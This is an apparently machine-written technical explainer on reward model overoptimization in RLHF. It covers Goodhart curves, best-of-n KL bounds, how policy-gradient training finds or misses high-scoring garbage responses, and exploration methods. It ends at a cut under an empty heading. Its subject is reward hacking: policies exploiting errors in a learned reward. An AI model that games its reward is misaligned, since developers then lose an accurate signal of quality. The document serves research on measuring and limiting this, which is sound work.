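# Limited exploration in RLHF and what stronger search finds in reward models

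## What do the smooth overoptimization curves measure, and what do they leave open?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models toward responses that people prefer. Developers use it for tasks such as summarizing a text or following an open-ended instruction, where no program can check whether a response is good. They start with a pretrained model and usually fine-tune it on example responses that people wrote. The result is the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developers then sample two responses to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. They use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they change the policy so that its responses score higher.

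*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formulation of the score. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). A one-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices people made. This constrains the scores of responses that resemble those in the data, but the score of a response unlike any of them is whatever the network extrapolates.

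Two common ways to raise the score are best-of-n sampling and policy-gradient reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest score. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning changes the policy by sampling responses from its current version and raising the probability of those that scored above average. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes many small steps, often with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

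In both cases the reward model stands in for what people want. The score being optimized is called the proxy reward, and the score that represents true quality in an experiment is called the gold reward. The two rise together at first, but past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

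Overoptimization curves usually have Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the horizontal axis, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the initial policy. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial policy, averaged over the trained policy's responses and measured in nats. For example, if training restricts the policy to a set of responses that had a total initial probability of 1 in 20, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats.

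For best-of-n the distance follows from n alone, provided that no two draws coincide or tie. Rank all responses by proxy reward, and let u be the share of the initial policy's probability that lies below a given response. A single draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound and can be far too high when responses repeat. If a model has only two outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when every single response is so improbable that n draws seldom contain a duplicate.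 That is a safe assumption for long answers and a weaker one for prompts that invite a two-word reply.

### The experiment behind the curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of the effect, at OpenAI. Fitting a curve takes many quality judgments, and human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. This was a 6-billion-parameter network from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. They used it to label 100,000 synthetic comparisons between pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10% of the comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policies were GPT-3 models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned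 on human demonstrations.

The researchers then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The reinforcement learning runs used PPO with no KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty itself. The best-of-n runs used up to 60,000 samples per prompt. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

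With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls how steeply the curve rises at first, and β controls how strongly it bends downward. Each method has its own values for both. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one α fit all proxy sizes, and only β changed. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later.

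The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n law than for the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing all the data, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) noted in the conference version, although they fit its coefficients on part of the data and tested the extrapolation on the rest. That formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small movements.

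Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the gold reward is highest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper's appendix gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The best-of-n law falls back to zero, no better than the initial policy, at twice the peak distance, which is four times the peak KL. The reinforcement learning law returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL.

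To show the scales, this example uses made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | Samples best-of-n needs | Gold reward, best-of-n law | Gold reward, reinforcement learning law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.58 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| 20.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.46 | 1.79 (peak) |
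| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.78 |

In this example, the gold reward falls from 1.25 to 1.16 in the largest feasible best-of-n run, and it would take more than 200 billion samples to fall back to zero. With weaker proxies, the gold reward peaks earlier and more of its decline can be measured. But each further nat multiplies the number of samples best-of-n needs by about 2.7, so the lower part of its curve is almost always extrapolated.

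Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) qualitatively reproduced the experiment's results with open models. They stopped best-of-n at 12,500 samples, about 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many responses to each of 1,000 prompts already took some 700 hours of GPU time. Most of their PPO runs stayed below a KL of 150, where they cut off the plots. They estimated KL differently for PPO, by averaging half the squared log-ratio, so the 150 and the 8.4 are not directly comparable. True quality can start to fall long before a run ends. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before this happened.

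A large KL divergence does not necessarily mean that the text is strange, because the divergence adds up over all the tokens (word fragments) in a response. A policy that has moved 100 nats from the initial policy over responses of 200 tokens has moved an average of half a nat per token. Each token it writes is then about 1.6 times as likely, in the geometric mean, as it was under the initial policy.

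### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

More comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, and found that the peak gold reward grows linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6.

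The larger policy did not overoptimize the proxy noticeably sooner, which is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion one. Gao and colleagues concluded that larger policies did not put more optimization pressure on the reward model. They suggested that a bigger policy may simply be a better model of the human demonstrations, and that RLHF then reweights what is already there. Two policy sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the first author, posting as leogao on the Alignment Forum, called the evidence "very preliminary".

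The KL penalty, which developers add to keep the policy near its starting point, made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL. A run with the penalty followed the same gold curve but stopped at a lower KL. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend heavily on the training settings. Coste and colleagues did eliminate overoptimization with a large enough penalty, but that penalty markedly reduced performance.

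Gao and colleagues also used their law to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during training. With k equal rounds, the formula gains a term βd log k, which moves the peak to k times its original distance. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. Fresh comparisons come from responses that the current policy already writes, so they correct only the errors that training has already reached.

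### What one prompt looks like

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, but individual prompts behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the example "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the 12-million-parameter proxy looked at the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's responses and picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes as swirling clouds full of debris, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. It picked the same sentence at n = 1,000. At n = 3,000 it picked a definition of a bore hole, with a gold reward of 0.27, and at n = 30,000 a remark about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55.

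So the gold reward for this prompt jumps down and then up, while the average over prompts changes smoothly. An average can decline smoothly because every response gets a little worse, or because a slowly growing share of prompts switches to a bad winning response. We can't tell which from the curve alone.

Every response from n = 3 upward is an ordinary English sentence or phrase, and the failures are off-topic answers to a riddle. None is adversarial in the strong sense of scoring highly with the reward model while being obvious garbage to any reader. The gold model is a learned network and makes errors too. It ranked the pothole above the sponge, which few people would. It also shares an architecture and much of its training with the proxies, and a response that exploits a weakness common to both networks counts as good in these curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledged in the 2023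 version that a synthetic setup can therefore give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The setup also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend, which leogao thought plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective.

### Why KL does not compare optimizers

Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, while in PPO without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores and later peaked at a higher gold reward. They concluded that KL gives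 clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

A policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward, such as adopting a new habit of phrasing, and accumulate KL without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Suppose a response has an initial probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, far too low for any sampling to find it, and a policy learns to give it in 1% of cases while otherwise behaving as before. The divergence is about 0.01 × (200 − 4.6), or a little under 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches with fewer than 20 samples. The policy has barely moved in KL, yet it now gives a response that was practically impossible to find by sampling, and neither fact determines how bad that response is.

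Even within one training method, KL can be a poor predictor of when overoptimization starts. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training runs that reward variety in the policy's output instead of closeness to the initial policy. In these runs, a 2.8B-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL values that 1B and 6.9B models passed without immediately collapsing.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

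Gao and colleagues interpreted their coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, connecting α with regressional Goodhart, which is selection on noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the fraction of each proxy gain that comes from noise equals the noise's share of the proxy's variance. When the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, half of the gain is real. This kind of noise slows improvement in the gold reward but can't produce a peak, because the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does.

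Extremal Goodhart arises when optimization pushes responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues attributed β, and hence the downturn, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart involves a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In these experiments, the effect of causal Goodhart would look much like that of noise.

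Adversarial Goodhart happens when the optimized system deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture it, since their models were not powerful enough to do this. They cautioned against extrapolating the laws to systems that could, and added that adversarial behaviour might come with phase changes, abrupt shifts that would break the trends.

### Two readings of a smooth curve

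The rise and fall appears in models from more than one laboratory. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning law to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the gold rating of a story-writing policy fell from a peak of 803 Elo points to 501. The pattern is real, but its explanation is open because the optimizers in all these studies draw their responses from a pretrained model or from a policy derived from one.

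One interpretation of the smooth curves is that reward model scores diverge gradually from true quality as responses become less like the training comparisons, and that no nearby response is worthless yet scores very highly. If so, a stronger optimizer would move further along a curve of the same general shape, and developers could use measurements from weak optimizers to decide when to stop optimizing.

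The other reading is that the optimizers never reached the bad errors. Terrible responses with very high scores may exist for most prompts but have so little initial probability that sampling almost never produces one, and a policy gradient cannot reinforce a response that was never sampled. The smoothness would then come largely from the search method, and a method that finds responses in another way could depart abruptly from the curve. The published runs cannot rule this out. If the worst responses to a prompt have a combined initial probability of one in a billion, a best-of-60,000 run misses all of them 99.994% of the time, and the measured curve looks the same as if they did not exist.

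## Which responses does policy-gradient training try?

Best-of-n sampling can only return responses that the initial policy produces, but policy-gradient training can find others because it changes the policy between batches. Each change still depends on the responses in the current batch, so the details of the update determine what training can find.

### One training step

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples a response to a prompt and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. Most current methods first subtract an average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each response an advantage

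Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

where Rᵢ is the response's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. It then changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = (η/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

η is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log-probability of response yᵢ to prompt x. PPO, the algorithm used for the 2022 overoptimization curves, usually estimates the average score with a second network.

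Suppose four answers to "Why is the sky blue?" score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and the two average answers contribute nothing.

To see what happens to all the other possible answers, imagine a policy that stores a separate number, a logit, for every response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The update changes the logit of a response z by

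Δlogit(z) = (η/G) · [(sum of Aᵢ over samples equal to z) − π(z) · (sum of all Aᵢ)]

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the second term disappears. A response that was not in the group keeps its old logit, however highly the reward model would have scored it. Its probability changes only because other logits change.

A real language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so if training reinforces answers that open with a compliment, compliments also become more likely in answers that were never sampled. But the scores of those unsampled answers still don't affect the update.

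If a response has a probability of one in a trillion, and that probability doesn't change during training, a run of ten million samples has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever producing it. If it does appear, in a group of eight where the other seven responses all get the same lower score, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. The advantage is the same whether the response scores one point higher than the others or a thousand, because dividing by the group's standard deviation σ removes the scale.

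Larger batches would do little to reinforce very unlikely responses. With infinitely many samples, and without the division by σ, the gradient for a response's logit is its probability times the gap between its score and the average score. If the one-in-a-trillion response scores ten points above average, its gradient is 10⁻¹¹. A response with a probability of 10% that scores one point above average has a gradient of 0.1, which is ten billion times larger.

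### Clipping, the KL penalty and falling entropy

PPO and GRPO can reuse a batch for several small updates, and clipping limits how far those updates move the policy. The algorithm divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy sampled the batch. Once that ratio has moved past a set bound in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) uses bounds of 0.8 and 1.28, which are common values. If the upper bound held exactly, a token with a probability of one in a million would need more than 50 batches to reach one half, and the policy would have to sample it in every one of them. Clipping therefore slows the rise in a rare response's probability after the policy samples it, but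 has little effect on whether the policy samples it in the first place.

The KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard result that the best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀ is the initial policy. This might seem to protect against very unlikely responses, but the exponential can outweigh a tiny initial probability. Take β = 0.1 and suppose that all other responses score the same. A one-in-a-trillion response then needs a lead of only 2.8 points to receive half of the total probability. If a reward model overrates some garbage text by that much, the penalized objective favours the garbage. A run that never produces it has simply not found the optimum of its own objective.

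Entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, usually falls during training, which narrows the search. Dymetman illustrates an extreme case with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The nine sequences, out of 27, whose first and last tokens match earn a reward of 1. The policy can look back only one token, so it cannot represent all nine in their original proportions. At β = 0.2, the optimized policy gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to just one of them. In almost every group sampled from such a policy, all the responses are identical, so the advantages are zero and learning stops.

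### The nearest successful policy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied why reinforcement learning erases fewer of a model's old skills than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more.

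Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the initial and trained models on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-labelling experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it produced a smaller divergence.

The movement may have been smaller because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, or because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two explanations by comparing four training objectives on the science questions.

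| Objective | Trains on its own samples | Learns from wrong answers | KL divergence at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Smaller |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | Larger |
| SimPO, a preference-based method | No | Yes | Larger |

The difference therefore came from the source of the samples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to on-policy data, and finds that neither the KL penalty nor the advantage calculation explains it. In those experiments, supervised training on samples from the initial policy alone was not enough, but drawing new samples at every pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting.

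Rejection sampling draws responses from a policy and discards the wrong ones. The remaining responses follow the distribution closest in KL divergence to the original policy, among all distributions that are always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest successful policy in this sense. Suppose that 1% of the initial policy's responses satisfy a grader legitimately and one in a trillion satisfies it through an exploit. The nearest fully successful policy then uses the exploit about once in ten billion responses.

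The proof assumes a right-or-wrong reward, a finite set of responses, and an exponential family of policies that includes at least one that always succeeds. It also assumes that each update projects completely onto that family, or that the projection errors have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally have the structure of an exponential family.

The result can fail under ordinary gradient steps, even for the simple policy with one logit per response. The logit of each correct answer grows in proportion to that answer's current probability. If one correct answer starts out twice as likely as another, it ends up more than twice as likely, whereas the nearest successful policy would keep the ratio at two. Dymetman also points out that the REINFORCE objective has the same value for every policy that is always correct, including one that always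 gives the same answer, so any tendency to reach a nearby policy must come from the path that training takes. These corrections make it even harder for a rare exploit to compete with common successful answers that earn the same reward.

### What a rare response costs

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) calculates how the number of reward queries needed for learning depends on the initial policy. The model in the paper generates N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and only its final linear layer is trained. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. If the policy that generates the samples gives the correct response a probability α, a variant of policy gradient can learn it with a number of reward queries that grows as 1/α. If that policy does no better than uniform guessing, α is k⁻ᴺ, and the number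 of queries grows exponentially with the length of the response.

They also proved a matching lower bound. For some problems, no algorithm that uses only the reward of a finished response can do substantially better. A better update rule would therefore not remove this barrier, but a reward after every token would. With ten possible tokens and a response of 20 tokens, the amount of training needed in the worst case then scales with 20 × 10 = 200 instead of 10²⁰. This requires a perfect grader, which returns 1 exactly when every token so far is correct. A learned process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, gives no such guarantee.

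As a check on a real model, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested two versions of Qwen3-8B, from before and after post-training, on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained version was more likely to answer correctly on much of the set, but on the hardest problems the estimated probability of a correct answer was zero for both versions.

The lower bound applies to learners that submit responses and receive rewards. It does not cover a search that uses a reward model's gradients, since those gradients carry information about untried responses.

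Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the same dependence in terms of coverage, the probability the initial policy gives to good responses. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best KL-penalized policy to its probability under the initial policy. It is roughly how many responses you would have to draw from the initial policy to find a good one.

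They proved that this coefficient, up to a cap exponential in 1/β, sets a minimum on the number of samples any algorithm in their framework must generate. An algorithm can avoid this minimum only by requesting rewards for a fixed fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a case where the initial policy almost never produces the one good response. An algorithm can then search blindly through the possible policies or keep sampling from the initial one, and both take exponentially long.

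Foster and colleagues distinguish the resources needed to generate responses from those needed to judge them. Deliberate exploration can keep the number of judgments small even when coverage is poor, but it cannot avoid the compute needed for generation. This distinction matters less when a fixed reward model scores the responses, because scoring then takes little compute and generation takes most of it.

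Training can also stall on a prompt because all the sampled responses score about the same. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3, where the constant depends on the model and the response length. The gradient can therefore be close to zero even when the average reward is poor. They showed that PPO has the same problem. Unlike the barrier theorem, this result covers graded and learned rewards. A garbage response that scores ten points above the rest but has a probability of one in a trillion adds only 10⁻¹⁰ to the reward's variance, so it barely affects the gradient.

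In a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, Razin and colleagues found three with many prompts where the pretrained model's rewards were low and barely varied. On two of these, reinforcement learning tended to change a prompt's reward less when its rewards had varied less at the start. The correlations between the change in reward and the initial standard deviation were 0.48 and 0.46, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 for supervised fine-tuning. A higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and an entropy bonus all failed to solve the problem.

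A short phase of supervised fine-tuning worked much better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. These experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, old models. GRPO's division by σ also enlarges small differences in score, but it does not help when every score in a group is equal.

### Graded scores can provide a path

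The barrier theorem and the proof in *RL's Razor* both assume right-or-wrong rewards. A reward model gives graded scores, so a response can be partly wrong in a way that already raises its score. The policy can learn the partial version first, and once that version has become common, the policy samples more extreme ones.

Suppose a reward model overrates six habits of style, such as flattering the user and ending with a moral, and each habit appears independently in 1% of the initial policy's responses. A response has all six with a probability of one in a trillion. If each habit adds a point by itself, ten million samples from the initial policy would contain about 100,000 examples of each, so training can reinforce them separately, and the policy soon writes responses with all six. But if the score rises only when all six appear together, responses with fewer earn no extra reward for training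 to reinforce, and the run will almost certainly never sample a response with all six.

Both cases end in the same response, which is improbable under the initial policy and bad to read. They differ only in whether the intermediate responses score higher than ordinary ones. We therefore can't predict from initial probability alone which errors reinforcement learning will find, although we can predict which ones best-of-n will find.

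Paths of this kind probably exist for exaggerated versions of ordinary style, because a reward model trained on human comparisons learns to give higher scores for features such as length and politeness. They are less certain to exist for strings of unrelated tokens, where half of an exploit may score no better than nonsense. Dilkes and colleagues note that random changes to individual tokens usually make a text incoherent, so adding randomness to the sampling does not supply useful intermediate steps.

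### Sharpening or expansion?

Researchers working on reasoning also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the initial policy. They often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training sharpens a policy if it raises pass@1 without raising pass@k at large k, and expands it if it raises both.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the sharpening view as a prominent one, based on the finding that initial models often catch up with their trained versions when they get enough attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the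 most likely token. The initial model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. A single random attempt by the initial model succeeded 23.5% of the time, so these solutions were fairly easy for it to find.

Other experiments found that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares two ways of training from the same pretraining checkpoint. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions came first, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened the policy. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned model had less to discover because it had already seen the solutions.

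Longer training may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that accuracy in one run rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which long, carefully controlled training let models solve problems beyond the initial model's range, and argues that choosing training problems by difficulty can have the same effect.

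The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because pass@k depends on the choice of k. If the initial policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 32 attempts will all fail 97% of the time. A training run that makes this solution common looks like expansion at k = 32 and like sharpening at k = 10,000. *Primitives and Paths* therefore treats pass@k as one practical measure of what a model can reach and warns against equating the two.

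The strongest theoretical claim for sharpening has a similar problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a result that these algorithms make no progress if the initial model cannot generate any correct answer. But a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string some probability, so this condition never holds exactly. In practice, how small a probability training can amplify depends on the number of samples and on whether training on easier problems helps with harder ones.

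If training sharpens the policy around ordinary responses, the policy samples fewer unusual ones later in training and is less likely to find a new exploit in the reward model. If training instead expands the range of responses the policy produces, the policy can reach high-scoring responses that best-of-n would not find with any practical number of samples. Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards do not show which effect dominates when the reward is a graded score that can be mistaken.

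### Exploring on purpose

Ordinary RLHF explores passively, relying on the randomness of the policy's own samples. One alternative is an exploration bonus, which raises the estimated reward of responses that the policy has rarely tried. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved that, under a KL penalty, training with a common form of this bonus leads to the same set of policies as training without it. Under several other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the initial policy already gives often. Their corrected bonus, which depends on the initial policy's probabilities, moved sampling toward less probable responses in their experiments and generally gave better results than passive exploration.

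During training, Dilkes and colleagues added one of five instructions, such as advice to look for a symmetry, to some copies of each mathematics problem. They then trained the model to give the successful answers without the instruction. This improved the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 5.0% relative to ordinary training. It did not help a 4-billion-parameter model, and the instructions had not widened that model's coverage.

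Exploration has a different effect when people keep judging the new responses. The number of judgments needed then depends on what each response is compared with. Under the standard preference formula, a response five points better than a weak alternative wins 99.3% of the time, and one six points better wins 99.8%, so telling the two apart takes many comparisons. Earlier guarantees therefore required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the range of the rewards. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced this to polynomial growth by periodically replacing the weak alternative with a better policy.

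Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the policy together, and used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a 9-billion-parameter model matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. The judgments came from a larger reward model rather than from people.

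In this setting, wider exploration shows a judge more of the reward model's errors, which the judge can correct. If the reward model is fixed, the same exploration exposes the policy to more errors that it can learn to exploit. The search still stayed close to ordinary text. Asghari and colleagues sampled the candidates for comparison from the current policy and allowed only the five most probable tokens at each position, which excludes most strange strings.

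### What exactly is limited?

"Limited exploration" can refer to the size of the training steps, the number of samples or the starting point, and each needs a different remedy.

Step size limits training when the policy has already sampled a high-scoring response but has not learned to produce it often. Clipping, a low learning rate, a strong KL penalty or the cap on a GRPO advantage can each limit how much the response's probability rises. A longer run or looser settings should then lead to more overoptimization, even with the same search method.

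Training can miss a rare response that it would find with more samples. Dilkes and colleagues made up to seven passes through about 14,100 problems with groups of eight, or up to about 56 samples per problem and 790,000 in total. An exploit that works on every prompt and has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the initial policy would appear about eight times in 790,000 responses from that policy. If the exploit works on only one prompt, the chance of seeing it in 56 attempts is about 1 in 1,800. Policy-gradient training therefore finds general exploits far more easily than prompt-specific ones. Best-of-60,000 searches each prompt much more thoroughly, but what it finds on one prompt doesn't help it on the next.

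Some responses are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include them. If a policy chose uniformly from 50,000 tokens, a particular string of 20 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and a policy trained on ordinary text may give a meaningless string an even lower probability. At that scale, more samples and larger steps make no practical difference. Training can reach such a response only if intermediate responses already score well or the initial policy makes the response less rare. Otherwise, the search has to use something other than the policy's own samples.

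## Would sampling near ordinary text produce a smooth curve by itself?

Best-of-n would produce a smooth curve with almost any reward model, including one that fails abruptly. The gold reward at each n is a weighted average over the initial policy's responses, and the weights shift so slowly as n grows that a sudden drop in quality appears as a gradual decline. Reinforcement learning is less tightly limited to those responses, so the same argument explains less there.

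### What best-of-n averages

As before, let u be a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of responses at rank u. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed best-of-n in these terms. Its average gold reward is

R(n) = ∫ g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

The function g depends only on the joint distribution of proxy and gold reward under the initial policy, so anyone who knew that distribution could draw the whole curve without running best-of-n.

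Suppose a reward model fails as abruptly as possible. Every response has a gold reward of 1, except for the thousandth of responses with the highest proxy rewards, which have a gold reward of 0. The expected gold reward of best-of-n sampling is then R(n) = 0.999ⁿ, which falls from 0.90 at n = 105 to 0.10 at n = 2,300. This decline is gradual, taking a 22-fold increase in n, or about 3 nats of KL divergence. Differentiating R with respect to log n shows that, however gold reward depends on proxy reward, R changes by at most 1/e, or 37%, of the range of gold rewards per unit of log n. Past the first few samples, a unit of log n is about one nat, so a best-of-n curve plotted against KL cannot contain an abrupt drop.

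Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the curve: the gold reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A flawed proxy can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount, so it ranks them exactly as the gold reward does.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve R(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward, but this is too strong. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses ranked between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, 1 for the top 0.001%, and 0 for the rest. R(n) then rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 30, falls to 0.06 at n = 5,000, and rises to 0.99 at n = 500,000. The theorem holds if the gold reward g itself has at most one turning point.

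### The factor-n cap

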